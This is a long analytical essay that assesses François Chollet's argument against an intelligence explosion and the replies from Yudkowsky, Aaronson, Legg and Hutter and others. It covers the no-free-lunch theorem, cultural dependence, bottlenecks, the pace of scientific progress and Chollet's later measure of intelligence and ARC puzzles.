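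Nobody can build a machine that does this exactly. We would have to run every program to find out which ones fit the data, and some would run forever without printing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance, a result known as the halting problem. Yudkowsky called Solomonoff induction "utterly intractable" for this reason. But his argument doesn't depend on the fourth predictor existing, because the first three exist and already differ in generality.

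The forum explainer *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* points out that even Solomonoff induction would do worse than chance forever on some sequences. No program could print such a sequence, however, because Solomonoff induction eventually learns every sequence that a program can print. So the theorem still holds, but the failures that offset Solomonoff induction's successes are in worlds very unlike ours.

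### A better defence of the theorem

Wolpert has defended the theorem's importance with a stronger argument than Chollet's. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he denied that he was recommending equal weights for all problems, which he regards as a mathematical tool. He argued that knowing the real weights are unequal doesn't tell us which learner to use, because unequal weights could favor learners that expect patterns to continue or put them at a disadvantage. If we average over every possible way of weighting the problems, all the learners are tied again.

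Wolpert illustrated this with two scientists who have the same list of methods for making predictions. Both test the methods on held-back data, but the first uses the one that did best and the second uses the one that did worst. Over all possible problems, the second scientist does just as well as the first. We all prefer the first only because we assume something about how the world is arranged, and he thinks nobody has stated that assumption formally.

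This is a modern version of David Hume's problem of induction, the problem of justifying our belief that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) made the connection explicit in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. They argued that any algorithm that works purely from data must have a built-in bias, and that this bias needs a justification. Equal weights need one too. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom they quote, observed that people who adopt equal weights are "a priori certain that the world is irregular", which is a strong assumption and conflicts with our everyday reliance on regularities such as the sunrise.

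I don't think Hume's problem helps Chollet, because it threatens every conclusion drawn from experience. That includes his own conclusion about systems nobody has built yet, which he bases on the observation that all known intelligent systems are specialised. Averaged over all possible problems, humans also do no better than octopuses or random-number generators. If that shows that machines can't have general intelligence, it also shows that humans can't be more capable than octopuses.

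Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an explanatory page to which Yudkowsky linked, contains a shorter version of this reply: human intelligence works in the real world, so no such theorem can rule out a machine that works at least as well. To argue that a machine could exceed human level, we also need something like Yudkowsky's ordering and evidence that humans are not at the top of it. The title's "often" is a necessary qualification, because the second law of thermodynamics resembles a no-free-lunch theorem and does forbid perpetual motion machines. But physicists have abundant evidence that the second law holds in our universe, while nobody has any evidence that all problems are equally likely in it.

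Equal averages can also hide differences that people care about. Wolpert and Macready noted that one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose by a narrow margin on many. The two would tie on average, but someone who wanted to avoid disasters would choose the first. There are also many "free lunch" theorems, as Wolpert stressed in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), and they give reasons to prefer one algorithm to another before seeing any data.

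### Measuring generality

Chollet was not the first to use the theorem in this way, and a reply had been in print for ten years. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

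Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of V over all environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

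For example, an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. (Realistic programs would be longer.) An agent that gets half the possible reward in the 10-bit environment therefore adds 512 times as much to its overall score as an agent that gets all the reward in the 20-bit one. This is why Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very simple program that records which actions have paid off in the past and usually repeats them. The simple program is hopeless at chess, but it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that combines Solomonoff induction with perfect planning, is at the top of the scale, but nobody can build it either.

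Bruce Edmonds raised the no-free-lunch objection against Legg and Hutter, who answered it in a few lines. They wrote that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. They conceded that some broader theorem might limit how well any computable agent can do on their measure, but they didn't know of one.

One problem with the measure is that its weights depend on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter illustrated the principle with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Wolpert objects that attempts to refute his theorems by favoring simplicity just assume one particular set of weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence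 by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to define it.

The measure also depends on the choice of programming language, because a program's length varies with the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, although they expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines. Like Solomonoff induction, the measure cannot be computed exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical test that approximates it.

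Legg and Hutter had described a coherent way for one agent to have more general intelligence than another, which is enough to answer Chollet's claim that general intelligence can't exist. They didn't find a single correct scale of intelligence, and weighting environments raises the same problem we had in weighting Kelly's dimensions.

### What if human intelligence is specialised?

The theorem does establish that every learner needs assumptions about its world. A machine with no assumptions would learn nothing from any amount of data, so its designers, or some earlier process of learning or evolution, must supply them. But the theorem doesn't rule out one learner being better than another across most of the problems in our world. Chollet was right that nothing is intelligent across *all possible* problems, but Good's argument only requires a machine that is better than us across a *wide range*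 of real ones. Even so, Chollet returned to the theorem in 2019, and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and his co-authors used it again in 2026.

That leaves Chollet's more modest claim, that human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human". His critics partly agree. Legg and Hutter described the human brain as "quite specialised" because much of it processes information from our particular senses. They also wondered whether people would score very highly on their measure compared with some learning algorithms. Yudkowsky accepted in his reply for MIRI that we would be helpless in a universe where an electron's charge today was unrelated to its charge yesterday.

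But he also pointed out that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. We didn't evolve to handle the Moon, but we coped because it has enough in common with the Earth for our ways of learning to work there. If "being human" means living as our ancestors did, we can do a great deal outside our speciality. Defining it as whatever humans can do makes the claim true by definition, so we learn nothing from it about how general we are.

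The sensible version of the claim is about degree. Evolution gave us assumptions that suit some problems better than others, so we learn faces easily and quantum mechanics with great difficulty. This seems clearly true, but it is awkward for sceptics about superintelligence, because a machine with different assumptions might outperform us at chemistry or programming. Yudkowsky remarked that natural selection didn't specialise us for building AI either.

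Chollet might answer that such a machine would just be another specialist, good at chemistry and useless elsewhere. That would be true if each field needed its own set of assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues instead that the real problems we care about share a lot of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural networks suit that structure well. We have to find out by experiment how widely a learner can succeed with one set of assumptions, because we can't deduce it from the theorem.

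## Does dependence on an environment prevent an intelligence explosion?

The rest of Chollet's 2017 case doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorem. He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system of brain, body, surroundings and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. Similarly, speeding up a conveyor belt won't increase a factory's output if everything else runs at the old speed.

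Yudkowsky began his reply for MIRI by saying that he knew of no major technical writer who thought a mind could solve problems independently of its situation. He and Chollet therefore agree that an AI needs an environment, but they disagree about how much it would need from that environment and how long it would take to get it.

### Octopus bodies and feral children

Chollet asked whether a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would survive for more than a few days. Our brains have built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes that sit in a moving head. He concluded that intelligence is tied to a particular kind of body.

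Yudkowsky answered with his coin predictors. The motor cortex, which controls movement, might never adapt, like the fixed forecast of 73 per cent heads. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That rule also starts at 73 per cent, because (72 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.73, but its forecast changes with new flips. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the forecast would fall to about 13 per cent after a thousand flips and below 8 per cent after ten thousand, so strong expectations slow learning but don't always prevent it.

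Nobody knows which kind of predictor the motor cortex resembles, but the answer hardly affects the argument. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and Yudkowsky expected that they could also learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, or train software to move its arms. The octopus argument therefore fails as an argument against an intelligence explosion. A mind in an unfamiliar body needs time to learn, but Chollet gave no reason to think that an AI would need decades rather than days.

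His next example was feral children, who he said can't acquire language or human behaviour once they return to civilisation, though he admitted the evidence was scarce. Research on children in institutions is more solid. *The effects of sociability on exploratory tendency and innovation repertoires*, a study of orangutans, summarises that research as showing that children who grow up with little social contact have deficits in language, intelligence and emotional development.

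Yudkowsky accepted that children need other people, but compared this need to the visual cortex's need for light. Nearly every child in our evolutionary past grew up with light and other people, so humans could evolve brains that rely on both. But we can't infer from this how much of our intelligence is stored in our culture, or whether an engineer could design a mind that needs less culture. His reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because children might also need culture for the knowledge it contains.

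### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Anthropologists have much better evidence for that than feral children provide. Robert Boyd's essay *Culture*, written for the Leakey Foundation, describes Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition to find the Northwest Passage. Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller with a large, well-equipped party. Ice trapped them for two winters and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit have raised children for at least 700 years.

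Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argued in *The cultural niche* (2011) that no human is nearly clever enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in any single habitat. Sometimes a clever person would even do worse by ignoring tradition. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. Someone who skipped a step to save time would notice nothing wrong, because cyanide does serious harm over the years even in amounts too small to taste.

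Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested the idea with a computer task in which people and learning bots produced virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. They did best when members could easily learn from one another and belonged to large, only partly connected populations. The participants' own reasoning mattered too, so the experiment doesn't support treating brains as unimportant.

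Yudkowsky's main reply was that chimpanzees also depend on their bodies, their surroundings and one another, and this "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps". Chollet is wrong to infer a fixed limit from dependence on an environment, because every animal has that dependence and it doesn't rule out an animal or machine far more capable than the rest.

Chollet could respond that civilisation took us to the Moon, and that the comparison credits our brains with what our culture did. Experiments partly support him. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a study in which Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world and much better on social ones. Our main advantage over chimpanzees may therefore be that we are good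 at learning from each other.

But our brains still give us this advantage. Chimpanzees raised in human homes haven't learned to read. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* found that social learning develops only among agents of middling capacity, because less capable agents behave too unreliably to be worth copying and more capable ones hardly need to copy. If that is true of machines, a sufficiently capable one might depend on culture less than we do. Humans seem to be an exception, though, since we are both very capable and very dependent on our teachers.

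A small improvement in brains can also make a large difference to culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post about how suddenly AI might improve, cites work on how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. A species that copies slightly better can therefore keep its discoveries much longer and build on them.

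The chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence about speed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the post quotes, pointed out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or for accumulating culture, so simple changes could have made them much better at both. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find such improvements along the way. The post objects that researchers can overlook a simple idea for years, as they did when they dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. Still, the post's author became only slightly more confident in a very fast rise.

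Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents, who coordinated on an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, another reply to Chollet, described 1.2 million people who played a Pokémon game together and took 394 hours to finish it, when a single child can finish it in about 25. Both examples miss Chollet's point that civilisation is powerful because people build on earlier work, which is very different from having a crowd choose each move. Kasparov had also studied generations of other people's chess.

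Yudkowsky gave a better reply when he asked whether an AI couldn't "eat the Internet". Each human child has to start learning from nothing, but engineers can copy a program along with everything it has learned. Crivello added that after building one such AI we could make a million more, which we can't do with a brilliant person. Chollet gave good reasons to think that an AI would need a culture, but no reason to think it couldn't have one. It could learn from our civilisation, and its copies could build up a shared body of knowledge of their own.

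### Geniuses and Go

Chollet argued that if intelligence mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve humanity's great problems and take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring proportionately exceptional power. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed in a post on the blog Windows on Theory that the individuals who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. He mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult.

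Scott Aaronson replied, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Crivello noted that Einstein was a patent clerk when he discovered special relativity, while many professors had more time, more colleagues and better libraries. These cases show that ability can matter a great deal at the frontier of knowledge, but not that circumstances are unimportant. Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton, which suggests that the mathematics of the time had made the discovery possible for more than one person.

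Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that humans differ very little from one another. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal in a species, and Einstein's brain was a slightly better version of everyone else's, not one a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster.

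Suppose that success is the sum of ability and circumstances, and that circumstances vary three times as widely as ability. Ability then accounts for only a tenth of the variation in success, and many brilliant people will lead ordinary lives, as Chollet observed. But a machine 30 standard deviations above the human average in ability would have an advantage equal to ten standard deviations of circumstances, more than any human could make up for by good luck. Chollet could reply that extra ability stops helping long before that point. He might be right, but the careers of people with high IQs aren't evidence either way, because none of those people is anywhere near that point, so Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument from IQ.

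In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) also gave an example of a machine that had surpassed human ability, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind had announced that October. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search explored where they led. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choice of moves and the winner of each game. The improved network guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. After three days, the program played at a superhuman level.

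Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He recalled that Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and many specialised components to matter more than a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better for it. Yudkowsky admitted that it was not a general AI. Its success did not settle the debate, since *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of both men's predictions, judged that Hanson had probably done a little better.

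AlphaGo Zero refutes the general rule that a machine can't greatly exceed what human civilisation has achieved at a task, though Deep Blue had arguably refuted it already. Yudkowsky went further and asked why an "AGI Zero" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) shouldn't surpass our understanding of how to reason well and do science in the same way. But Go differs from most of science because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, play it in seconds and determine the winner with certainty.

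AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in those three days. If each game had been a month-long experiment on living cells, a laboratory running a thousand experiments at a time would have needed about 400 years to finish them. A good scientist would learn far more from each experiment than AlphaGo Zero did from each game, but nobody can tell from Go how much more.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He conceded that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play" and said that a sceptic would now have to defend two claims. The first is that the world contains many facts that are hard to learn even for a machine that thinks extremely fast. The second is that AIs can't quickly absorb the facts people have already gathered. The sceptic doesn't seem to need the second claim, because an AI might read all our papers in a week and still have to wait for new experiments.

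Some fields, such as mathematics and programming, are much more like Go than cell biology is. A computer can check a proof or test whether a program works, so a machine can practise without waiting for physical experiments. Learning in these fields may still be less straightforward than in Go. Dwarkesh, in *Eric Jang*, called AlphaGo the cleanest worked example of search, self-play and learning from experience. He contrasted it with language models, where a simple form of reinforcement learning requires identifying which of more than 100,000 pieces of text mattered to the result.

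AI research is the field that matters for an intelligence explosion, and it includes a lot of programming but also slow, expensive experiments. AlphaGo Zero therefore weakens Chollet's argument most for the parts of AI research where a computer can easily check the answers, and it provides little evidence about the other parts.

### Researchers who think a thousand times faster

Chollet claimed in 2017 that even if one part of a system can improve itself, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". He also claimed, more boldly, that our brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

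Yudkowsky tested the bolder claim with a thought experiment in which AI researchers could think a thousand times faster in a virtual world, where they had ordinary computers but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI would then progress about 50 times as fast. That is a factor of 20 less than the speedup in thinking, because everything else didn't speed up.

We can work out what this guess requires using Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and the rest can't be sped up, then thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole process 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/1,000) times as fast.

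| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | about 50 times |
| 99% | 91 times |

Even the first row would double the pace of AI research, a large change that contradicts Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck. To defend that claim, he would have to say that thinking takes up almost none of a researcher's time. Crivello noted that AI companies were offering some researchers a million dollars or more a year, which also suggests that good brains were scarce.

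Yudkowsky's factor of 50 is much less secure. It requires thinking to take up about 98 per cent of the time, leaving 2 per cent for experiments and everything else. But he also wrote that making the computers a thousand times faster would speed up research by "at most a factor of 5". If the speed-up were close to five, computing would take about 80 per cent of the time, and faster thinking could speed up research by only a quarter. Both guesses can be roughly right only if researchers change how they work, for example by thinking harder and running smaller experiments. Yudkowsky expected them to do that, but he gave no evidence about how far thought can replace computing.

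His reply refutes the claim about brains but not the general bottleneck argument. The table even illustrates that argument: if half of the work can't be sped up, no amount of extra intelligence will more than double the pace. Yudkowsky answered that clever agents look for ways round a bottleneck and often find them, which is why the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and is still growing. That is a good reason to doubt that any particular bottleneck will be permanent. But finding a way round takes time, and an intelligence explosion has to be fast.

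Chollet's summary of his 2017 essay listed "contingent bottlenecks, diminishing returns, and counter-reactions" among the reasons that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially. People who now rest their case mainly on bottlenecks are giving more weight to an argument he already made. To add something new, they would need evidence about which bottlenecks matter and how much they slow progress. Economists have since looked for clues by studying research productivity.

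### Is progress linear?

Chollet claimed that civilisation improves itself at a roughly linear pace. He argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He generalised that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, following the rule X(*t* + 1) = *a* × X(*t*) with *a* greater than 1.

Yudkowsky replied that a glance at world GDP refutes this. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year follows Chollet's rule with *a* equal to 1.03, and the world economy has grown more or less exponentially for a long time. Crivello pointed out that output per person has also soared, so population growth can't be the whole explanation. These figures disprove the general claim. In his summary, Chollet says more cautiously that self-improving systems "tend to" improve linearly or along an S-curve. But an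 S-curve might not flatten until far above the human level.

However, exponential GDP growth is compatible with Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly. Suppose scientists make one important discovery a year, and each raises the world's output by 2 per cent. The number of discoveries grows linearly, but output grows exponentially, doubling every 35 years. Whether our "problem-solving abilities" grow linearly or exponentially depends on how we measure them, and the passages Yudkowsky quotes contain no unit of measurement.

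Exponential growth in GDP is also not an explosion in Good's sense. Good expected each improvement to bring the next one sooner, but an economy that always grows by 2 per cent a year has a constant growth rate. Crivello's history is more relevant because it describes very slow growth for thousands of years, then much faster growth after the industrial revolution. This shows that growth rates can jump, but the change took place over centuries and had many causes besides cleverer inventors.

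Yudkowsky conceded much of the point about science, writing "I broadly agree with respect to recent history" and allowing that we might be running out of new physics to discover. He also blamed human bureaucracies for getting in their own way, which he didn't expect to happen inside a single unified agent. He offered no evidence that bureaucracy was to blame, and said that explaining what is wrong with science would take "a much longer discussion". Comparing fields that have a lot of administration with fields that have little could test the idea.

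Whether machines could speed up science depends on why it is slow. If committees waste researchers' time, a machine could avoid the problem. Chollet also mentioned that researchers need ever longer training and work in ever narrower specialities. Yudkowsky fairly answered that this is a limit of human brains, since knowledge can't be copied from one brain to another. But if science is slow because the remaining discoveries are harder to make, they will be harder for machines too.

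Barak denied that science was progressing linearly. He thought it had been speeding up because scientists use its results to get more results. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. He expected this to continue as people improved their tools, without anyone simulating a population of geniuses. Like Chollet, he attributed progress to civilisation and its tools, but he reached the opposite conclusion about its pace. So even if the environment argument is true, it doesn't imply slow progress. Barak gave examples but no measurements, and Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries of physics also rests on judgement.

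Chollet was very confident, given how little of this anyone had measured. In *Quickies*, a blog post of December 2017, Aaronson found "some valuable critiques" in the essay but nothing close to a proof, by the strict standards of computer science, that an intelligence explosion is impossible, as the title claimed. He called Chollet's certainty "wholly unwarranted", and said the same of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side. Aaronson had become more worried about AI over the previous decade because deep learning had worked so much better than he expected. He said he didn't know how much more of human thinking computers might match with a few more orders of magnitude of processing power.

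## Did François Chollet change his argument after 2017?

The title of Chollet's essay that Aaronson criticised in 2017 called an intelligence explosion an "impossibility", while another version of the title calls it an "implausibility". The change is a substantial concession, since implausible things sometimes happen, and it removes the claim that Aaronson found unproved. But we can't tell from the wording why the title changed, so we have no reason from it to credit Aaronson or anyone else. On Twitter at the time, Chollet dismissed the replies.

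Chollet spoke more openly about his argument in a September 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman asked him for a controversial idea that had drawn criticism online, and Chollet chose his doubts about the intelligence explosion, which he said had met "a lot of pushback". He said that his argument wasn't "a mathematical proof of anything" and that he only wanted to question a dominant narrative. In 2017 he had claimed to know "for a fact", from a theorem, that general intelligence doesn't exist, so the interview narrows his claim to certainty.

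Chollet named none of the people who had pushed back. He said that for many of them the singularity was "a belief system" and part of their identity, so questioning it was almost like telling them that God doesn't exist. That may well be true of some of his readers, but it only explains why critics are upset. Longino's standard of uptake requires an answer to their criticism.

### Science as a self-improving machine

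Chollet repeated the environment argument almost unchanged. He told Fridman that people who expect an explosion treat intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, "like the height of a building". He argued that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time. Without the problem, Einstein would have had only "potential intelligence" and might have stayed a patent clerk.

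Chollet repeated his environment argument in the 2019 interview. Yudkowsky had already agreed that minds need environments. The Einstein example doesn't help Chollet much either, because people would give a very capable AI the big problems they were stuck on.

Fridman also mentioned AlphaGo and asked whether ability could explode at one specific task. Chollet answered that in "a specific vertical", or single field, this was "probably possible to some extent". This concession matters because Chalmers's version of the explosion argument starts from a single self-improving capacity, so Chollet would have to explain why AI research isn't such a field, and he didn't.

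Chollet based his argument on bottlenecks. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" and that science is the best example. Science gives us computers, instruments and the internet, which speed up science. He called science superhuman because it solves problems that no individual could, so he treated it as evidence of how a self-improving superhuman system behaves. He thought science consumed exponentially more people and money while progressing at a steady, linear rate.

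In 2017 Chollet offered no unit for measuring scientific progress. He later cited a study by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries. His claim that science progresses linearly therefore belongs under "given new evidence", however we judge the study.

He attributed the pattern to what he called exponential friction. He imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and fires its engine harder in proportion. Air resistance keeps it from reaching infinite speed, and without air another limit would do the same. In science, new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute and more colleagues to keep up with, and they need more expensive equipment because earlier researchers have already done the easy experiments.

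The first two of these are limits on humans, an objection much like the one Yudkowsky made in 2017. Fridman gave Chollet a chance to answer it by asking whether AI systems would be unable to escape the friction. Chollet replied that science was "a very good way to model" a self-improving AI, and added, "That's my intuition." He had new evidence about science, but no evidence that machines would have the same problems.

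Chollet also suggested that progress stayed linear because the scientific community *expects* linear progress and adjusts its spending to maintain it. This weakens his case. If he is right, the historical pace partly reflects how much effort people chose to make, and a different amount of effort could have produced a different pace.

Suppose total research effort in a field doubles every 20 years, and each discovery makes the next one harder by just enough to keep the pace at one a year. If machines joined in and effort doubled every year, the pace would settle after a few years at 20 discoveries a year. Progress would be linear in both cases, so exponential friction can prevent runaway acceleration and still allow science to move 20 times as fast.

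### Skill is not intelligence

Two months after the interview, Chollet (2019) tried to define intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, having said that believers in an intelligence explosion misunderstood it. He began by distinguishing intelligence from skill. A person who plays chess well must be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to learn it using an ability that also works for other things. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its designers can give it as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

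His example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. He added that, as far as he knew, no one had found a use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero outside board games.

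This partly answers Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero, although Chollet didn't present it as a reply. The program's millions of practice games gave it enormous skill at Go but little ability to learn anything else. However, a machine with enormous skill at AI research could drive an intelligence explosion however it got that skill. Chollet would also have to show that a machine can't gain that skill through massive practice, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

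Chollet then arranged systems by how far they can go beyond what they, or the people who built them, have already met.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases its designers have fully covered | A program that has listed every possible game of noughts and crosses |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within one area of life | Walking into a strange kitchen and making coffee |
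| Extreme | Entirely new tasks across many areas | Humans, and possibly some other animals |

In 2019 Chollet placed deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, at the local level. He allowed that methods derived from it might later do more.

His definition of intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. He expressed it as a formula that fills several pages with its definitions, but its core is short:

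intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

*Value* is how much we care about the task, and *skill* is the level the system reaches. *Priors* are the useful knowledge it starts with. *Experience* is the useful information it receives in training that it hasn't already absorbed. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much a good solution has to differ from the simplest rule that works perfectly in training.

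Chollet illustrated the last term with points on a line. A learner is given two examples, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true", so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true. The simple rule gets it wrong, while a learner that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

Suppose two systems learn a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors worth 0.2. These numbers are invented, and value and skill are set at 1. The quick learner needs experience worth 0.4, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The slow learner has to see the same facts repeatedly, so it needs experience worth 1.0 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. They end up with the same skill, but by this formula the first is twice as intelligent. A third system with the complete solution built in would score zero, because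 it would have nothing left to work out.

Chollet's formula fits badly with what he had just told Fridman. He had objected to treating intelligence as a property of a brain, whereas his formula gives a score to a system. The score still depends on the environment, through the tasks we choose and the lessons the system receives. But once those are fixed, we can ask which of two systems is more intelligent, and engineers can try to raise the score by changing only the system. Chollet recommended this approach, writing that researchers could treat the creation of an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, with an approximation of his formula as the target. This leaves a narrower version of his environment argument, that intelligence cannot be measured apart from some set of tasks.

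### General "in a limited sense"

Chollet also returned to the no-free-lunch theorem and no longer claimed that it rules out general intelligence. He still wrote that an algorithm has to suit its problems to do better than chance, but he now accepted that the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit the theorem's equal weighting of all possible problems. Yudkowsky and Aaronson had made the same point against him in 2017. Chollet didn't mention the essay or its critics when he made it, so we can't tell whether he got it from them.

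Chollet still argued that a learner needs assumptions, and he added that our inborn ones are the source of our ability to generalise, not a limit on it.

This allowed him to separate two ideas that the 2017 essay had run together. One is success at "any task at all", which the theorem rules out. The other he called universality, meaning success at any task that someone could practically tackle in our universe. The theorem says nothing against universality, so whether humans have it became a question about evidence, and he offered some:

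- We plan badly more than a few years ahead.
- We have little working memory, so we struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in our heads.
- We are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but if the task is to find the *longest* route, we do worse than one of the simplest methods a computer can use.
- We solve shape-packing puzzles easily in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

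Chollet concluded that human intelligence is general "in a limited sense". He compared it to physical fitness, much as Alexander later compared intelligence to strength. People who are good at one physical task tend to be good at others, and human bodies can do many things that never came up on the savannah where they evolved, but even the fittest person would die at once on the surface of Venus.

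His evidence about humans is convincing, but it also helps his opponents, because a machine could do better than we do on every item on the list. Chollet accepted this and wrote that there is no reason in principle to think human efficiency is the maximum. People might build machines that generalise better than we do or across a wider range of tasks, and "such systems would feature intelligence beyond that of humans". Kelly had called that idea meaningless. Chollet could now say how the "superhuman AI" he had expected in 2017 would surpass humans.

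Chollet therefore narrowed his claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence to the claim that intelligence is general only over some range of tasks. By Lakatos's standards this narrowing is respectable, because the new claim has more content than the old one and can be tested. Chollet still rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all minds on one absolute scale. He thought the human range of tasks was the only one we can use for now, and he called it "conceptually unsound" to aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in any absolute sense. But few people who worry about superintelligence need AGI in that sense, because their worry also applies to a machine that outdoes humans across the tasks humans care about.

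### Trouble with the formula

Chollet claimed only that his definition of intelligence was useful, not that it was the one true definition. Most of his formula's weaknesses matter little for its intended purpose, but they matter more if we use the formula to argue about superintelligence.

Chollet's formula leaves out time. A machine that needed a thousand years of computing to learn from a single example would score as high as one that did it in a second. Chollet noted the omission and suggested that others might add computing, energy or time to the formula. But the dispute about an intelligence explosion is largely about speed, and a machine that needs a huge amount of data to learn might still become highly capable before a more efficient one does.

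Chollet's measure also gives odd results for some of the best thinking people have done. Newton's law of gravity is roughly the simplest rule that fits the past movements of the planets, and it also predicts their future movements. Discovering the law from old observations therefore has almost no generalisation difficulty by Chollet's definition, and a machine that did it would get almost no credit, even though finding the simplest rule can be extremely hard. In 2024 Chollet described, with apparent approval, the principle that the shortest program generalises best, which is difficult to reconcile with a measure that gives credit only where the shortest program fails.

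Chollet's formula also depends on the value we assign to each task. He acknowledged that these values are subjective, and he is right that every measure of this kind needs such weights, but they raise the same weighting problem as Kelly's dimensions. Like Solomonoff induction, the formula cannot be computed exactly, so anyone who wants to use it needs a practical substitute.

### Coloured grids

In the same paper, Chollet supplied a substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (later ARC-AGI). It is a set of puzzles that look like items from an IQ test. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with an "input" and an "output" in each pair. In one puzzle, a red shape slides across the grid until it touches a blue one. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the examples and draw the output for a new input, choosing the size of the grid and the colour of every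 square. The test-taker gets three attempts, and a nearly correct grid earns no marks.

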